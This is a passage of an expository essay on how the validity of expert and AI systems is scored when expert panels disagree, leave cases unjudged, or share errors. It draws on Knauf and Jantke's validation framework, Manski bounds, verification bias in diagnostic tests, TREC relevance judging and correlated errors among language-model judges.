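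The formula can also penalise experts for learning from the exercise. Suppose that A sees the anonymous answer z, realises that it is right, and now rates z as correct and y as incorrect, again with certainty. The system's score rises to 0.69, as it should. But A's own competence falls from 0.83 to 0.67, because A no longer approves of his or her original answer and so loses the sixth awarded for consistency. Jantke and colleagues foresee that experts may change their minds, and they prevent this from reducing the component for stability, but not the one for consistency.

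They divide the components into three groups and give each group a third of the weight because they found no reason to prefer one. They do not claim to have measured the right weights. Testing whether the formula identifies competent experts would require using it on cases with known answers and checking whether the experts with high values are right more often.

### The test with the birds

Knauf and colleagues report an experiment on another part of their method, choosing the test cases, which happens before the panel rates anything. They used the Ornithologist, a program with 71 rules that identifies 65 types of birds from up to 14 inputs, such as length. Testing every combination of inputs would have required about 35 billion cases.

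Their method uses the rules to find the values at which a conclusion can change. If a rule applied to birds longer than 20 inches, for example, the method would test a length of 20 inches, one slightly below and one slightly above. It would skip other lengths, since each would give the same result as one of these three. After removing further duplicates, the researchers had 317 cases. They had also generated 1,063 cases for which the program should reach no conclusion, but at first they left these out.

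They then planted 36 errors in the program and ran the original and the altered version on the test cases. An error counted as found if the two versions gave different answers to a case that used the altered rule. They found 26 of the 36 this way. The researchers report that small adjustments to the method would have exposed nine of the other ten, and that finding the last one required the 1,063 additional cases, for a total of 1,380.

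The researchers declared the original program valid by definition and used it as the expert instead of an ornithologist. This gave them a complete and infallible reference, which a validator normally lacks. Because there was no panel, there was no disagreement and no competence to estimate. The experiment therefore supports the method of choosing cases but did not test the scoring formula.

Validators can use the rating procedure on any system, because it needs only questions and answers. But the method of choosing cases requires rules that a person can read, which a neural network doesn't have, so validators of language models have to choose cases another way.

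Knauf and colleagues also estimated the cost of fully validating such a program. They assumed that further selection would leave 345 cases and that each of three experts would need five minutes to solve a case and one minute to rate a solution. With generous allowances for interruptions, the work would take each expert two weeks and cost $25,800 in total.

### A store of past judgements

Experts' time is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to reuse their judgements. *The Power of Experience* (Knauf, Tsuruta and colleagues, 2004) describes a "validation knowledge base", which stores the best-rated solution to each case from earlier sessions. Each entry also includes the names of the experts who proposed and rated the solution, the raters' ratings and certainties, the date and a description of the field. In a new session, the panel rates the stored solutions along with its own and the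 system's, so it may have to rate an answer that none of its members thought of.

Knauf and colleagues have the validator reuse the old solutions but not the old ratings, although reusing the ratings would save more time. They give two reasons. Knowledge and circumstances change, so a solution that was best some years ago may now be wrong. Also, people base commercial and political decisions on a validity statement, so somebody has to answer for it, and the current panel can do so only if its members have judged the solutions themselves. The validator hides the old ratings and the names from them to keep their judgement independent. The panel need not rate a stored solution separately if it is the same as the system's, since they will rate the system's solution anyway.

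Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez (2005), in *Towards Modeling Human Expertise*, tested the store on a program that chooses a wine to go with a dinner. They picked this subject partly because they could not pay their three experts and hoped the experts would enjoy it. They had 42 test cases and ran four sessions of 28 cases each. In the fourth session, the store contributed a solution not otherwise under consideration in 24 of the 28 cases. In two of these, the panel rated the stored solution best.

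The share of previously stored cases that received a new best solution rose from 50% in the second session to 57% in the third and 61% in the fourth, although the researchers had expected the store to need fewer new entries as it filled up. They report that all three experts changed their minds about a remarkable number of cases. A software agent replaced one expert in each of these sessions, so the change of panel may explain some of the new solutions. Doctors' judgements are probably more consistent, since wine is a matter of taste, but the experiment still supports the decision to ask the current panel again.

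The software agents were an early attempt to replace the expert. An agent repeated its expert's last answer on a case or, if there was none, the answer of the most similar expert. In the fourth session, the agent gave the same wine as its expert in only 8 of 28 cases and the same rating in 82 of 122. The researchers attributed part of this to the experts changing their minds. They also recognised that it was a mistake to design the agent as if an expert who had once proposed one wine would reject all the others.

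### Panels that grade language models

Developers of language model benchmarks now use much larger expert panels. For example, 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, according to the survey paper *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a response can gain points for a useful statement and lose them for a harmful one. A rubric is a more detailed reference than a single verdict of "acceptable", but somebody still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion.

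Physicians often disagree about that too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that 94.1% of the cases it analyses had exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements were ties. In Jantke and colleagues' formula, if two equally competent experts are sure and disagree, the system gets a local validity of 0.5, whichever of them is right. A third opinion would be needed even to tell which view is more common.

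The analysis also cannot separate lasting differences between physicians from temporary ones, because no physician graded the same case twice. The MYCIN evaluators sometimes rated identical treatments differently on the same form, and the wine experts changed their minds between sessions, so the physicians may be inconsistent too. Having some of them grade a few cases again would be an easy way to estimate how often they disagree with themselves.

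*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, is closer to the MYCIN study. Experts in the relevant occupation receive a request, its files and two or more anonymous pieces of finished work, which they rank. For the 220 public tasks, a comparison took more than an hour on average. At that rate, the 1,380 ratings that Knauf and colleagues expected of each expert would take about eight months of full-time work.

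The experts rank the work but do not judge whether it is acceptable, so a win rate measures how the system compares with the people who supplied the human work. It is weaker evidence that the system's output belongs to the target behaviour R. A model's report may beat a human's even though both are bad, or lose even though a client would have been happy with it.

GDPval's developers also trained a model to imitate the experts' comparisons, much as the software agents were meant to imitate the wine experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses GDPval to study how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. It uses language models as judges and checks one of them against human experts on a small sample.

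| Who is compared | What they judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two MYCIN evaluators (1979) | Whether a prescription is acceptable | 59.1% |
| Two human experts in GDPval (2025) | Which piece of work is better | 71% |
| GDPval's automated grader and a human expert (2025) | Which piece of work is better | 66% |
| Pairs of AI judges in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) | How a system's work compares with an expert's | 72.3–77.2% |
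| One AI judge and human experts in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) | Whether the system's work at least ties with the expert's | 71.9% (23 of 32) |

The tasks and the possible verdicts differ, so the table does not show that experts agree more today than in 1979. The last figure comes from only 32 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The AI judges agree with each other slightly more often than GDPval's human experts do, but that does not make them more accurate, since similar models may share preferences.

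If each question has exactly one right verdict, the rate at which experts agree puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. When two experts disagree, at most one of them is right, and when they agree, at best both are. If they agree 71% of the time, as in GDPval, their average accuracy is at most 71% plus half of the remaining 29%, or 85.5%. For the MYCIN evaluators the limit is 79.6%, so on average they misjudged at least a fifth of the prescriptions. If the experts' mistakes were independent, their average accuracy would be about 82% for GDPval and 71% for MYCIN, and shared mistakes would lower it further. These limits don't hold if a question can have more than one right verdict, and two specialists may reasonably differ about a second antibiotic. But in that case, a rejection by one specialist is no longer good evidence that the system made an error.

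## How do cases that no expert can judge distort the score?

A scoring formula can handle disagreement between experts by weighing their verdicts against each other, but it has no verdicts to weigh when no expert is sure of the answer. The validator must then decide how to count the case, and that decision can change the score more than a real improvement in the system would.

### Zero divided by zero

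The formula for local validity counts only experts who are sure of their rating, so if nobody is sure, it divides zero by zero and is undefined. One sure expert is enough to prevent this, because being sure is itself enough to give an expert some competence.

Jantke and colleagues assign a missing rating a certainty of 0, the same as an unsure one, and explain in a footnote that they do this only to keep the formulas simple. The formula therefore treats "I cannot judge this" and "probably correct, but I'm not sure" alike. If three experts all lean towards approving an answer but none of them is sure, the formula ignores their ratings.

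One such case also makes the global validity undefined, because an average is undefined if any of its terms is. A programmer who hits this error would probably replace the missing value with zero or skip the case, and the two fixes give different scores.

The estimate of an expert's competence involves the same division. A third of it comes from the sure ratings that colleagues give the expert's own answer. If no colleague is sure, this component is also zero divided by zero. This happens on every case when the panel has only one expert, since there are no colleagues.

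The 1997 report gives no rule for either situation. In their 2002 article, Knauf and colleagues explain the same weighted average without mentioning cases on which nobody is sure. The closest thing to a rule comes from 2004, when Knauf and colleagues considered experts who leave before a session ends. They set the missing components of such an expert's competence to 0, because they would rather underestimate an expert than overestimate one. This would determine a lone expert's competence, but it does not help with a case on which every verdict is missing.

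Underestimating an expert can also lead to overestimating the system. Suppose that expert A and the system give the same answer, that expert B gives another, and that each expert rejects the other's answer with certainty. Both experts have a competence of 0.67, so the system scores 0.50. If B had missed the solving session and only rated the answers, B would keep only the certainty component of competence under the 2004 rule, which is worth 0.17. The system's score would then rise to 0.80, even though B still rejected its answer with the same certainty.

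The software agents that stand in for absent experts don't remove the problem either. In *Towards Reducing Human Involvement in Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez, 2005), an agent gives no rating, with a certainty of 0, when it has neither an earlier rating by the expert it stands in for nor a similar expert to copy. The case may then remain undefined.

If the agent finds a similar expert, it can turn an unjudged case into a judged one based on that similarity. Knauf and colleagues list 24 ratings from their third session with the wine program, in which an agent matched its human expert 17 times. An agent that rejected every solution would have matched 16 times, because the expert rejected 16 of the 24. The agent accepted three of the eight solutions that the expert accepted.

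### What the omniscient panel was for

The framework needs no rule for unjudged cases because it assumes that the panel is omniscient as a team. Knauf, Gonzalez and Jantke (1999) make this assumption in *Validating Rule-Based Systems*, but also note that competence varies across the inputs. The two statements are compatible because the members may fill each other's gaps. Such a team could in principle judge every answer the system might give, since any answer that no member considers correct for a given input must be unacceptable.

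Even this assumption does not guarantee that the formula returns a value, because the formula uses ratings and certainties, not sets of knowledge. A member who knows that an answer is acceptable may still be unsure of it. The problem is worse for bad answers. Suppose the boiler program from the earlier example recommends the thermostat for fault 5. Neither expert holds this pair, but each knows only that it is missing from their own knowledge. To conclude that the answer is wrong, an expert would have to know that the team as a whole has missed nothing, which is the validator's assumption. If both experts say they are unsure, the local validity is undefined even though the team is omniscient.

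By the 1997 report's definition, an expert knows at least one answer to every question that has one, but the report also allows experts to answer "unknown". Real experts need this option, but once they use it, the validator can no longer assume that they know an answer to every question that has one.

Jantke and colleagues see no reasonable way to measure a system's validity where its behaviour lies completely outside the knowledge of all available experts. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how the validator should treat such cases when averaging. If the validator omits them, the score covers only part of the test, but including them requires a value that nobody has established.

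### Three scores for one system

Suppose a test has 100 cases, and experts can judge the system's answer in 80 of them and accept 72 of those answers. For simplicity, assume each judged answer has a local validity of either 1 or 0.

| How the validator treats the 20 unjudged cases | Calculation | Score | Number of the 20 that would have to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 72 ÷ 80 | 0.90 | 18 |
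| Counts them as failures | 72 ÷ 100 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Counts them as successes | 92 ÷ 100 | 0.92 | 20 |

Dropping the 20 cases that nobody could judge involves an assumption about them, even though it may look neutral. As an estimate for all 100 cases, the resulting score of 0.90 is correct only if the system is right in 18 of those 20. The score is also much closer to the 0.92 obtained by counting all 20 as correct than to the 0.72 obtained by counting them all as wrong.

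The general calculation is short. Let p be the share of cases that the experts judge, a the average local validity of those cases, and u the share of the unjudged cases in which the system is right. The true score, assuming that the experts' verdicts are correct, is

true score = p × a + (1 − p) × u

Nobody knows u, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the true score lies between p × a and p × a + (1 − p). In the example, p is 0.8 and a is 0.9, so the true score is between 0.72 and 0.92.

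These bounds come from the economist Charles Manski's work on missing data, including *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). Economists often have outcomes for only some of the people they study. They may know the wages of people who have jobs, for example, but not what the others would earn. Manski first calculates what the data show without any assumption about the missing outcomes, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. If a validator has good reason to think that the system does no better on the unjudged cases than on the judged ones, u is at most 0.9 and the upper bound falls from 0.92 to 0.90, which is the score from dropping the unjudged cases.

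The distance between the bounds is 1 − p, the share of unjudged cases, and a larger test does not reduce it. With 10,000 cases, of which the experts judge 8,000 and accept 7,200, the bounds are still 0.72 and 0.92. A larger test reduces only sampling error, so a validator could report 0.90 with a very small margin of error and still be wrong by as much as 0.18.

The bounds also show whether a validator can tell if a system reaches a minimum validity, v_min. If v_min is 0.80, the system in the example passes only if it is right in at least 8 of the 20 unjudged cases, but a validator who drops these cases would declare it valid. To be certain that a system reaches v_min, the validator needs p × a to be at least v_min. Since a cannot exceed 1, p must be at least v_min too. If the experts judge only 90% of the cases, nobody can establish a validity of 0.95 without assumptions about the rest,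 even if the experts accept every answer they judge.

If some cases have more weight than others, p is the judged share of the total weight. Suppose the 20 unjudged cases are the dangerous ones and each counts three times as much as any other case. The total weight is then 140, and the bounds widen to 0.51 and 0.94. This could easily happen, since a hospital may well care most about the unusual patients its specialists find hardest to assess.

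### The better system can score lower

Validators often compare two systems to see which is better, and unjudged cases can distort this comparison more than they distort a single score. Suppose validators run a second system on the same test and the same 20 cases remain unjudged.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 80 judged cases | 72 | 68 |
| Reported score if the validator drops the rest | 0.90 | 0.85 |
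| Right, of 20 unjudged cases (unknown to the validator) | 4 | 18 |
| Right, of all 100 cases | 76 | 86 |
| Bounds that the validator can calculate | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.88 |

The validator would choose the first system, although the second gets ten more cases right per hundred. Counting the unjudged cases as failures would lower the scores to 0.72 and 0.68 but leave the order unchanged, and counting them all as successes wouldn't change the order either. Any rule that gives both systems the same credit for the same unjudged cases will keep the wrong order.

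The first system leads by four judged cases, so the second overtakes it if it is right in at least five more of the unjudged cases than the first. Without further information, a lead is safe only if it is larger than the number of unjudged cases, so here it would have to be at least 21.

The validator can often do better by comparing the systems' answers with each other, which doesn't require an expert. If both systems give the same answer to an unjudged case, both are right or both are wrong, so only the unjudged cases where their answers differ can affect which system is ahead. If the two systems agreed on 17 of the 20, at most three cases could favour the second system, and a lead of four would be safe.

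The systems may also differ in which cases remain unjudged. Whether experts can judge a case depends on the answer as well as the question, and an expert who can assess one system's familiar answer may be unable to assess another's unusual one. How the validator treats unjudged cases therefore affects what kind of answer developers have reason to produce. In the example, the experts reject eight of the first system's answers. If its developers replaced these eight with answers too obscure for anyone to judge, and the validator dropped unjudged cases, the score would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 with no additional correct answers. Counting unjudged cases as failures removes this incentive, but it penalises a system for every good answer that the experts can't judge.

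### Why the unjudged cases are not a random sample

Experts usually leave a case unjudged because it is hard, so the 80 judged cases are unlikely to be a fair sample of the 100. Dropping the other 20 can therefore bias the estimate, which would not happen if the judged cases had been chosen at random.

A case that is hard for experts is not necessarily hard for the system. An expert system's rules come from specialists, so they probably cover little beyond what the specialists know, and dropping the cases that no expert can judge would make the system look better than it is. A chess program that calculates millions of positions may do best in positions that human players cannot judge, so dropping those would make it look worse than it is. Dropping unjudged cases can therefore easily rank two systems of different kinds in the wrong order.

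The framework also discourages experts from declining to rate a solution. On a panel of three, an expert who declines to rate one of the other solutions loses about 0.08 of their competence on that case. Knauf and colleagues propose using records of past competence to select experts for later panels, although they advise caution because the data may be incomplete or unrepresentative. Validators who followed this proposal would tend to invite the experts who had most often claimed to be sure, so the number of unjudged cases would fall from one session to the next even if nobody had learned anything.

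Many tests have no unjudged cases because their makers removed them or never wrote them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 difficult questions that specialists in many fields wrote to test language models. Each question must have a known answer that is unambiguous and easy to verify. This is reasonable for a test that a program scores, but it means specialists contribute only questions they can already answer. The judged share p is therefore 1 for the test, but nobody knows p for the fields the questions come from, so nobody can calculate the bounds for those fields.

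The older framework is better in this respect. Knauf and colleagues derive the test cases from the system's rules, without asking whether an expert could solve them, so gaps in the experts' knowledge show up as unjudged cases. Their framework still leaves some room for selection, because their criteria for reducing the number of cases include the competence and availability of experts. The calculation they publish, however, uses only criteria that concern the field and the outputs.

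Benchmark builders may also discard questions on which experts disagree. *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023) is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its most widely used subset, Diamond, contains 198 questions from a pool of 546. Broadly, a question qualifies for Diamond if two experts other than its author both answer it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who try it get it wrong.

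Requiring both experts to succeed removes hard questions as well as faulty ones. Suppose that half the questions in a pool are easy and half are hard, and that an expert has a 95% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 60% chance for each hard one. If the two experts work independently, about 90% of the easy questions remain but only 36% of the hard ones, so easy questions now make up 71% of the test. A system that answers 95% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones would score about 0.73 on the whole pool and 0.82 on the filtered test. Diamond's condition about non-experts has the opposite effect, because it removes questions that are easy for outsiders. The remaining questions are difficult for most people but settled among experts, so a high score on them is little evidence of how a system performs on questions that experts still dispute.

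SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose tests OpenAI audited in 2026, came from such a filter, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. Ninety-three software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three reviewing each task. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three reported a serious problem with its description or tests, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the filtered one.

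Part of the increase is probably a correction and not just the result of easier questions. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed tests that reject correct programs. But many real requests are as vague as the ones OpenAI removed, so users can't assume that the model will solve a third of real requests.

### Patients whom nobody examined further

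Medical statisticians call a similar distortion verification bias. To evaluate a diagnostic test, researchers compare its results with those of a more reliable examination, such as a biopsy. Doctors are more likely to order this examination for patients whose test was abnormal, so the patients who have it do not represent everyone who was tested.

Statisticians have often illustrated the problem with data on liver scans that Drum and Christacopoulos published in 1972. Of 650 patients, 344 had a further examination that established whether they had liver disease.

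| Scan result | All patients | Examined further | Diseased | Not diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 429 | 263 | 231 | 32 |
| Normal | 221 | 81 | 27 | 54 |

Among the examined patients, the scan was abnormal in 231 of the 258 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 90%. It was normal in 54 of the 86 who did not have it, a specificity of 63%. But doctors had examined 61% of the patients with abnormal scans and only 37% of those with normal ones, so many of the patients whose disease the scan missed were probably never examined.

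Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, showed how to correct for this. For each scan result, their method applies the rate of disease among the examined patients to everyone with that result. Of the examined patients with abnormal scans, 88% were diseased, which suggests about 377 of all 429 patients with abnormal scans were diseased. Of the examined patients with normal scans, 33% were diseased, which suggests about 74 of all 221. The corrected sensitivity is 377 out of an estimated 451 diseased patients, or 84%, and the corrected specificity is 74%. The uncorrected figures overstated how well the scan detected disease and understated how well it cleared healthy people.

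The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those doctors examined were no more likely to have the disease than the others. It fails if doctors also chose whom to examine by something nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looked. Without any assumption about the unexamined patients, Manski's reasoning gives a sensitivity anywhere between 58% and 94%.

A validator could apply the same correction to an AI system. Suppose the 100 cases in the earlier example consist of 60 routine and 40 rare ones. The experts judge 57 of the routine cases and accept 55, and they judge 23 of the rare cases and accept 17. Applying each group's acceptance rate to the whole group gives about 58 + 30 correct answers, or a score of roughly 0.87 instead of 0.90. This correction accounts for most of the unjudged cases being rare, but it also assumes that the 17 rare cases the experts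 could not judge are no harder for the system than the 23 they could. Here the verdicts are missing because the experts found the cases too difficult, so this assumption is more doubtful than the corresponding one about the liver scans.

### Documents that nobody read

Researchers who evaluate search engines have measured how much unjudged items affect a ranking of systems. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the American standards institute NIST, uses document collections far too large for anyone to read in full for every query. People judge only the documents that the participating systems rank highest, commonly the top 100 from each, for relevance. The usual scores count every other document as irrelevant, so unjudged cases count as failures. A new system would get no credit for relevant documents that no earlier system found.

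In *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, Buckley and Voorhees (2004) removed more and more relevance judgements and checked whether the ranking of the search systems changed. With the usual measures, it changed considerably once many judgements were missing. They proposed a measure called bpref, which preserved the original ranking much better. It ignores unjudged documents and is based only on how often a system places documents judged irrelevant above those judged relevant. But they removed judgements at random, so their experiment does not show that ignoring unjudged items would also work when the gaps are in the hard cases.

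Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested a more realistic kind of gap in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* They ran modern neural search systems on a collection from 1999 and had people judge the documents these systems found that nobody had judged before. The vast majority of these documents were not relevant, whereas many should have been if the old judgements had been unfair to the new systems. They also ranked all the systems with the old judgements and with the enlarged set, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.99, where 1 means the same order.

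So the reversal in the example of the two systems is possible but not inevitable. In this collection, counting unjudged items as failures did almost no harm, partly because only a tiny fraction of the roughly half a million documents is relevant to any one query, so an unjudged document is very probably irrelevant. A validator has no similar reason to think that an answer the experts could not judge is wrong.

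The documents were unjudged because reading them all would have cost too much, not because no expert could judge them. Anyone who paid for the reading could get a verdict, which is how Voorhees and colleagues measured the distortion. If no expert can judge an answer, paying for more of the same experts' time will not produce a verdict. The validator can still calculate the bounds, but not where the true score lies between them.

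## What happens when the experts are wrong and the system is right?

When no expert can judge a case, the ratings have a visible gap, but when experts are sure of something false, the ratings look complete and the validator cannot tell from them that the score is wrong. Jantke and colleagues list three ways a panel can mislead a validator. An expert may hold a false belief, so that E_i contains a pair outside R. The system may contain the same error, in which case that expert cannot detect it. Experts may also contradict each other.

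A contradiction does the least damage because the validator can see it, unlike the other two failures. If only the expert is wrong, a correct system loses credit for disagreeing, and if both are wrong in the same way, the system gains credit for its error. Jantke and colleagues note that this second failure is certain when a system's designer also validates it, since the designer's mistakes are in both the program and the reference. They still defend asking the people whose knowledge went into the system, mainly because there is often nobody else to ask.

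### A perfect system that scores 0.90

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the reference is right on 900 of them. A perfect system agrees with the reference on those 900 and disagrees on the other 100, so it scores 0.90.

A system could be right on 950 questions and make its errors independently of the reference's, meaning that it is no more likely to err on questions the reference gets wrong than on the others.

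| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 855 | 95 |
| System wrong | 45 | 5 |

The system agrees with the reference on the 855 questions that both get right. It also agrees on the five that both get wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its score is therefore 0.86. The validator would count the other 140 answers as errors, although 95 of them are correct.

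If r is the accuracy of the reference and a that of the system, then with independent errors

score = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

When r is 0.9, this simplifies to 0.1 + 0.8a. A validator who knows r can reverse the calculation to recover the system's accuracy, (0.86 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.95. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a similar method for tests in which one language model judges another. Its estimate accounts for how often the judge accepts a right answer and how often it accepts a wrong one.

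The simple correction above works only if the errors are independent. A system that copies the reference is right on 900 questions but scores 1.00, which the correction converts to an accuracy of 112.5%. The validator would at least notice that error, because an accuracy above 100% is impossible. In other cases the corrected figure is wrong but still possible, so the validator has no such warning.

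| System | Right, of 1,000 | Errors shared with the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Errors independent of the reference's | 950 | 5 | 0.86 |
| All its errors shared | 950 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Copy of the reference | 900 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Copies every error and adds 100 more | 800 | 100 | 0.90 |

The first and last systems have the same score, although one is perfect and the other gets a fifth of the questions wrong. Even if a validator knew that the reference is right 90% of the time, a score of 0.90 would show only that the system's accuracy is between 80% and 100%.

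### Two bishops against a knight

Chess players long believed that a king and knight could usually draw against a king and two bishops. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position, with the knight near a corner and its king beside it, that seemed impossible to break down. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, used a computer to work backwards through every position of this ending, which is feasible with only five pieces. His database showed that the side with the bishops wins from most positions, including the one that Kling and Horwitz thought safe, although winning the knight can take as many as 66 moves.

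Suppose that in 1980 a validator had asked a program whether the bishops can force a win from the Kling–Horwitz position. A correct program would have answered yes. Three grandmasters would probably have answered no, rated each other's answers as correct and the program's as incorrect, and been sure every time. The formula of Jantke and colleagues would then have given each grandmaster a competence of 1, the maximum, and the program a local validity of 0. The lone dissenter in the earlier example, where at least one expert took the system's side, scored 0.29. A program that repeated the textbooks would have scored 1. After 1983, a well-informed panel would have given the same two programs the opposite scores.

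The grandmasters could have partly defended their answers by citing tournament rules, which let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The longest of these wins take more than that. Whether "yes" is acceptable for such a position depends on whether the question is about chess in theory or a tournament game.

### Estimating accuracy without the true answers

Thompson could calculate the target behaviour for this ending, but most validators cannot do so for their own tasks. They can still learn something from how often raters agree, even if nobody knows a single true answer.

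Suppose three raters, one of which may be the system, answer the same yes-or-no questions. Their errors are independent, and each rater is equally likely to err whether the true answer is yes or no. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, their rate of agreement A₁₂ satisfies

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. The solution for the first rater is

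(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2A₂₃ − 1)

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24, or 0.64. Taking the square root gives 2a₁ − 1 = 0.8, so the first rater is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others. We must also assume that the raters do better than guessing, because raters who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same three agreement rates.

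The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general method in 1979, which allows more than two possible answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as estimating a separate table of error rates for each rater, along with the probability of each possible true answer. The method can start by treating the majority's answers as true and estimating how often each rater is wrong. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Jantke and colleagues also weight experts by how much others agree with them, but one case at a time, whereas Dawid and Skene's estimate draws on all the cases.

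S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter, working on diagnostic tests, showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough to estimate error rates if the cases come from two groups with different shares of true yeses. Each group gives a four-cell table with three independent proportions, so there are six observed numbers. These match the six unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the share of true yeses in each group. A validator with one doctor and one program could use patients from a specialist clinic and from a general practice. But the method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both groups, which is doubtful if the clinic's patients are also harder to diagnose.

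All these calculations go badly wrong if raters share errors. Suppose rater 1 is right 90% of the time, and raters 2 and 3 are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer. Rater 1 agrees with each of them on 66% of the questions, and they agree with each other on 100%. The formula estimates rater 1's accuracy at 66% and that of the other two at 100%. The best rater appears to be the worst because the calculation treats every agreement between raters 2 and 3 as independent confirmation. If rater 1 were an AI system and the others were two doctors with the same training, the validator would conclude that the doctors never make mistakes.

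### Certifying a system as better than its judges

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, look for bounds on accuracy instead of exact values. Their first bound is an upper limit on the average accuracy of human annotators. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs shows that the average accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement rate.

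This is somewhat stricter than the limit given earlier for experts who judge yes-or-no questions. For the MYCIN evaluators, it falls from 79.6% to about 77%. (Strictly, the average must include each annotator's perfect agreement with himself or herself, which raises the bound when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues calculate it both ways.)

Their second bound is a lower bound on the system's accuracy. They assume that when the reference is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. The system's true accuracy is then at least its rate of agreement with the reference, which is the ordinary benchmark score. If this lower bound is above the upper bound for the humans, the system is more accurate than the average annotator, even though the annotators supplied the reference.

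In the yes-or-no example, two experts who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of the questions. The upper bound for them is about 0.91. The system that is right 95% of the time scores only 0.86 against one such expert, so the method does not certify it. Against the majority vote of five such experts, which is right 99% of the time, the same system would score 0.94 and pass. The method therefore needs several annotators per question, and it can easily fail to certify a system that is better than the experts.

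Xu and colleagues first tested their assumptions on pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, in which ten online workers had to name the most common colour or shape. A program had generated the pictures, so the true answers were known. Both assumptions held. They then applied the bounds to published results on two language tasks:

| Task | Upper bounds for the average annotator | Best model's lower bound | Confidence that the model is better |
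|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.939 and 0.960 | 0.971 | 47–62% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 0.660 and 0.790 | 0.591 | not certified |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.879 and 0.904 | 0.919 | above 99.9% |

The confidence figures cover only the chance that the sample of questions was unrepresentative, not the chance that an assumption is false. In the picture task, the researchers trained their models on generated images, whose contents they knew. The language models in the third row had learned from human labels, so they may have picked up human mistakes, in which case the second assumption could fail. A copy of the reference would score 1.00 and get a certificate however often the reference was wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of true answers wherever possible. Their standard is also modest, since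 a model can beat the average online annotator and still be worse than a specialist.

Errors that the annotators share with one another do less harm here because they make the annotators agree more often. This raises the upper bound and makes it harder for a system to pass. False certificates come from errors that the system shares with the reference.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

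Developers now often have several language models judge another model's work, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

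Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each model used this way overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Kohli asked how many independent opinions a panel of such judges is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number of judges is

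k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The result is k if ρ is 0, and 1 if all judges err on exactly the same items. Kohli used nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time.

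On these items, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote (72.0%). On another dataset it beat the majority vote by 0.8 points, but the best single judge did better still, and identifying that judge requires the true answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same thing for panels of small open models, panels of leading models and panels that mixed the two. The judges had to pick the better of two responses.

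| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
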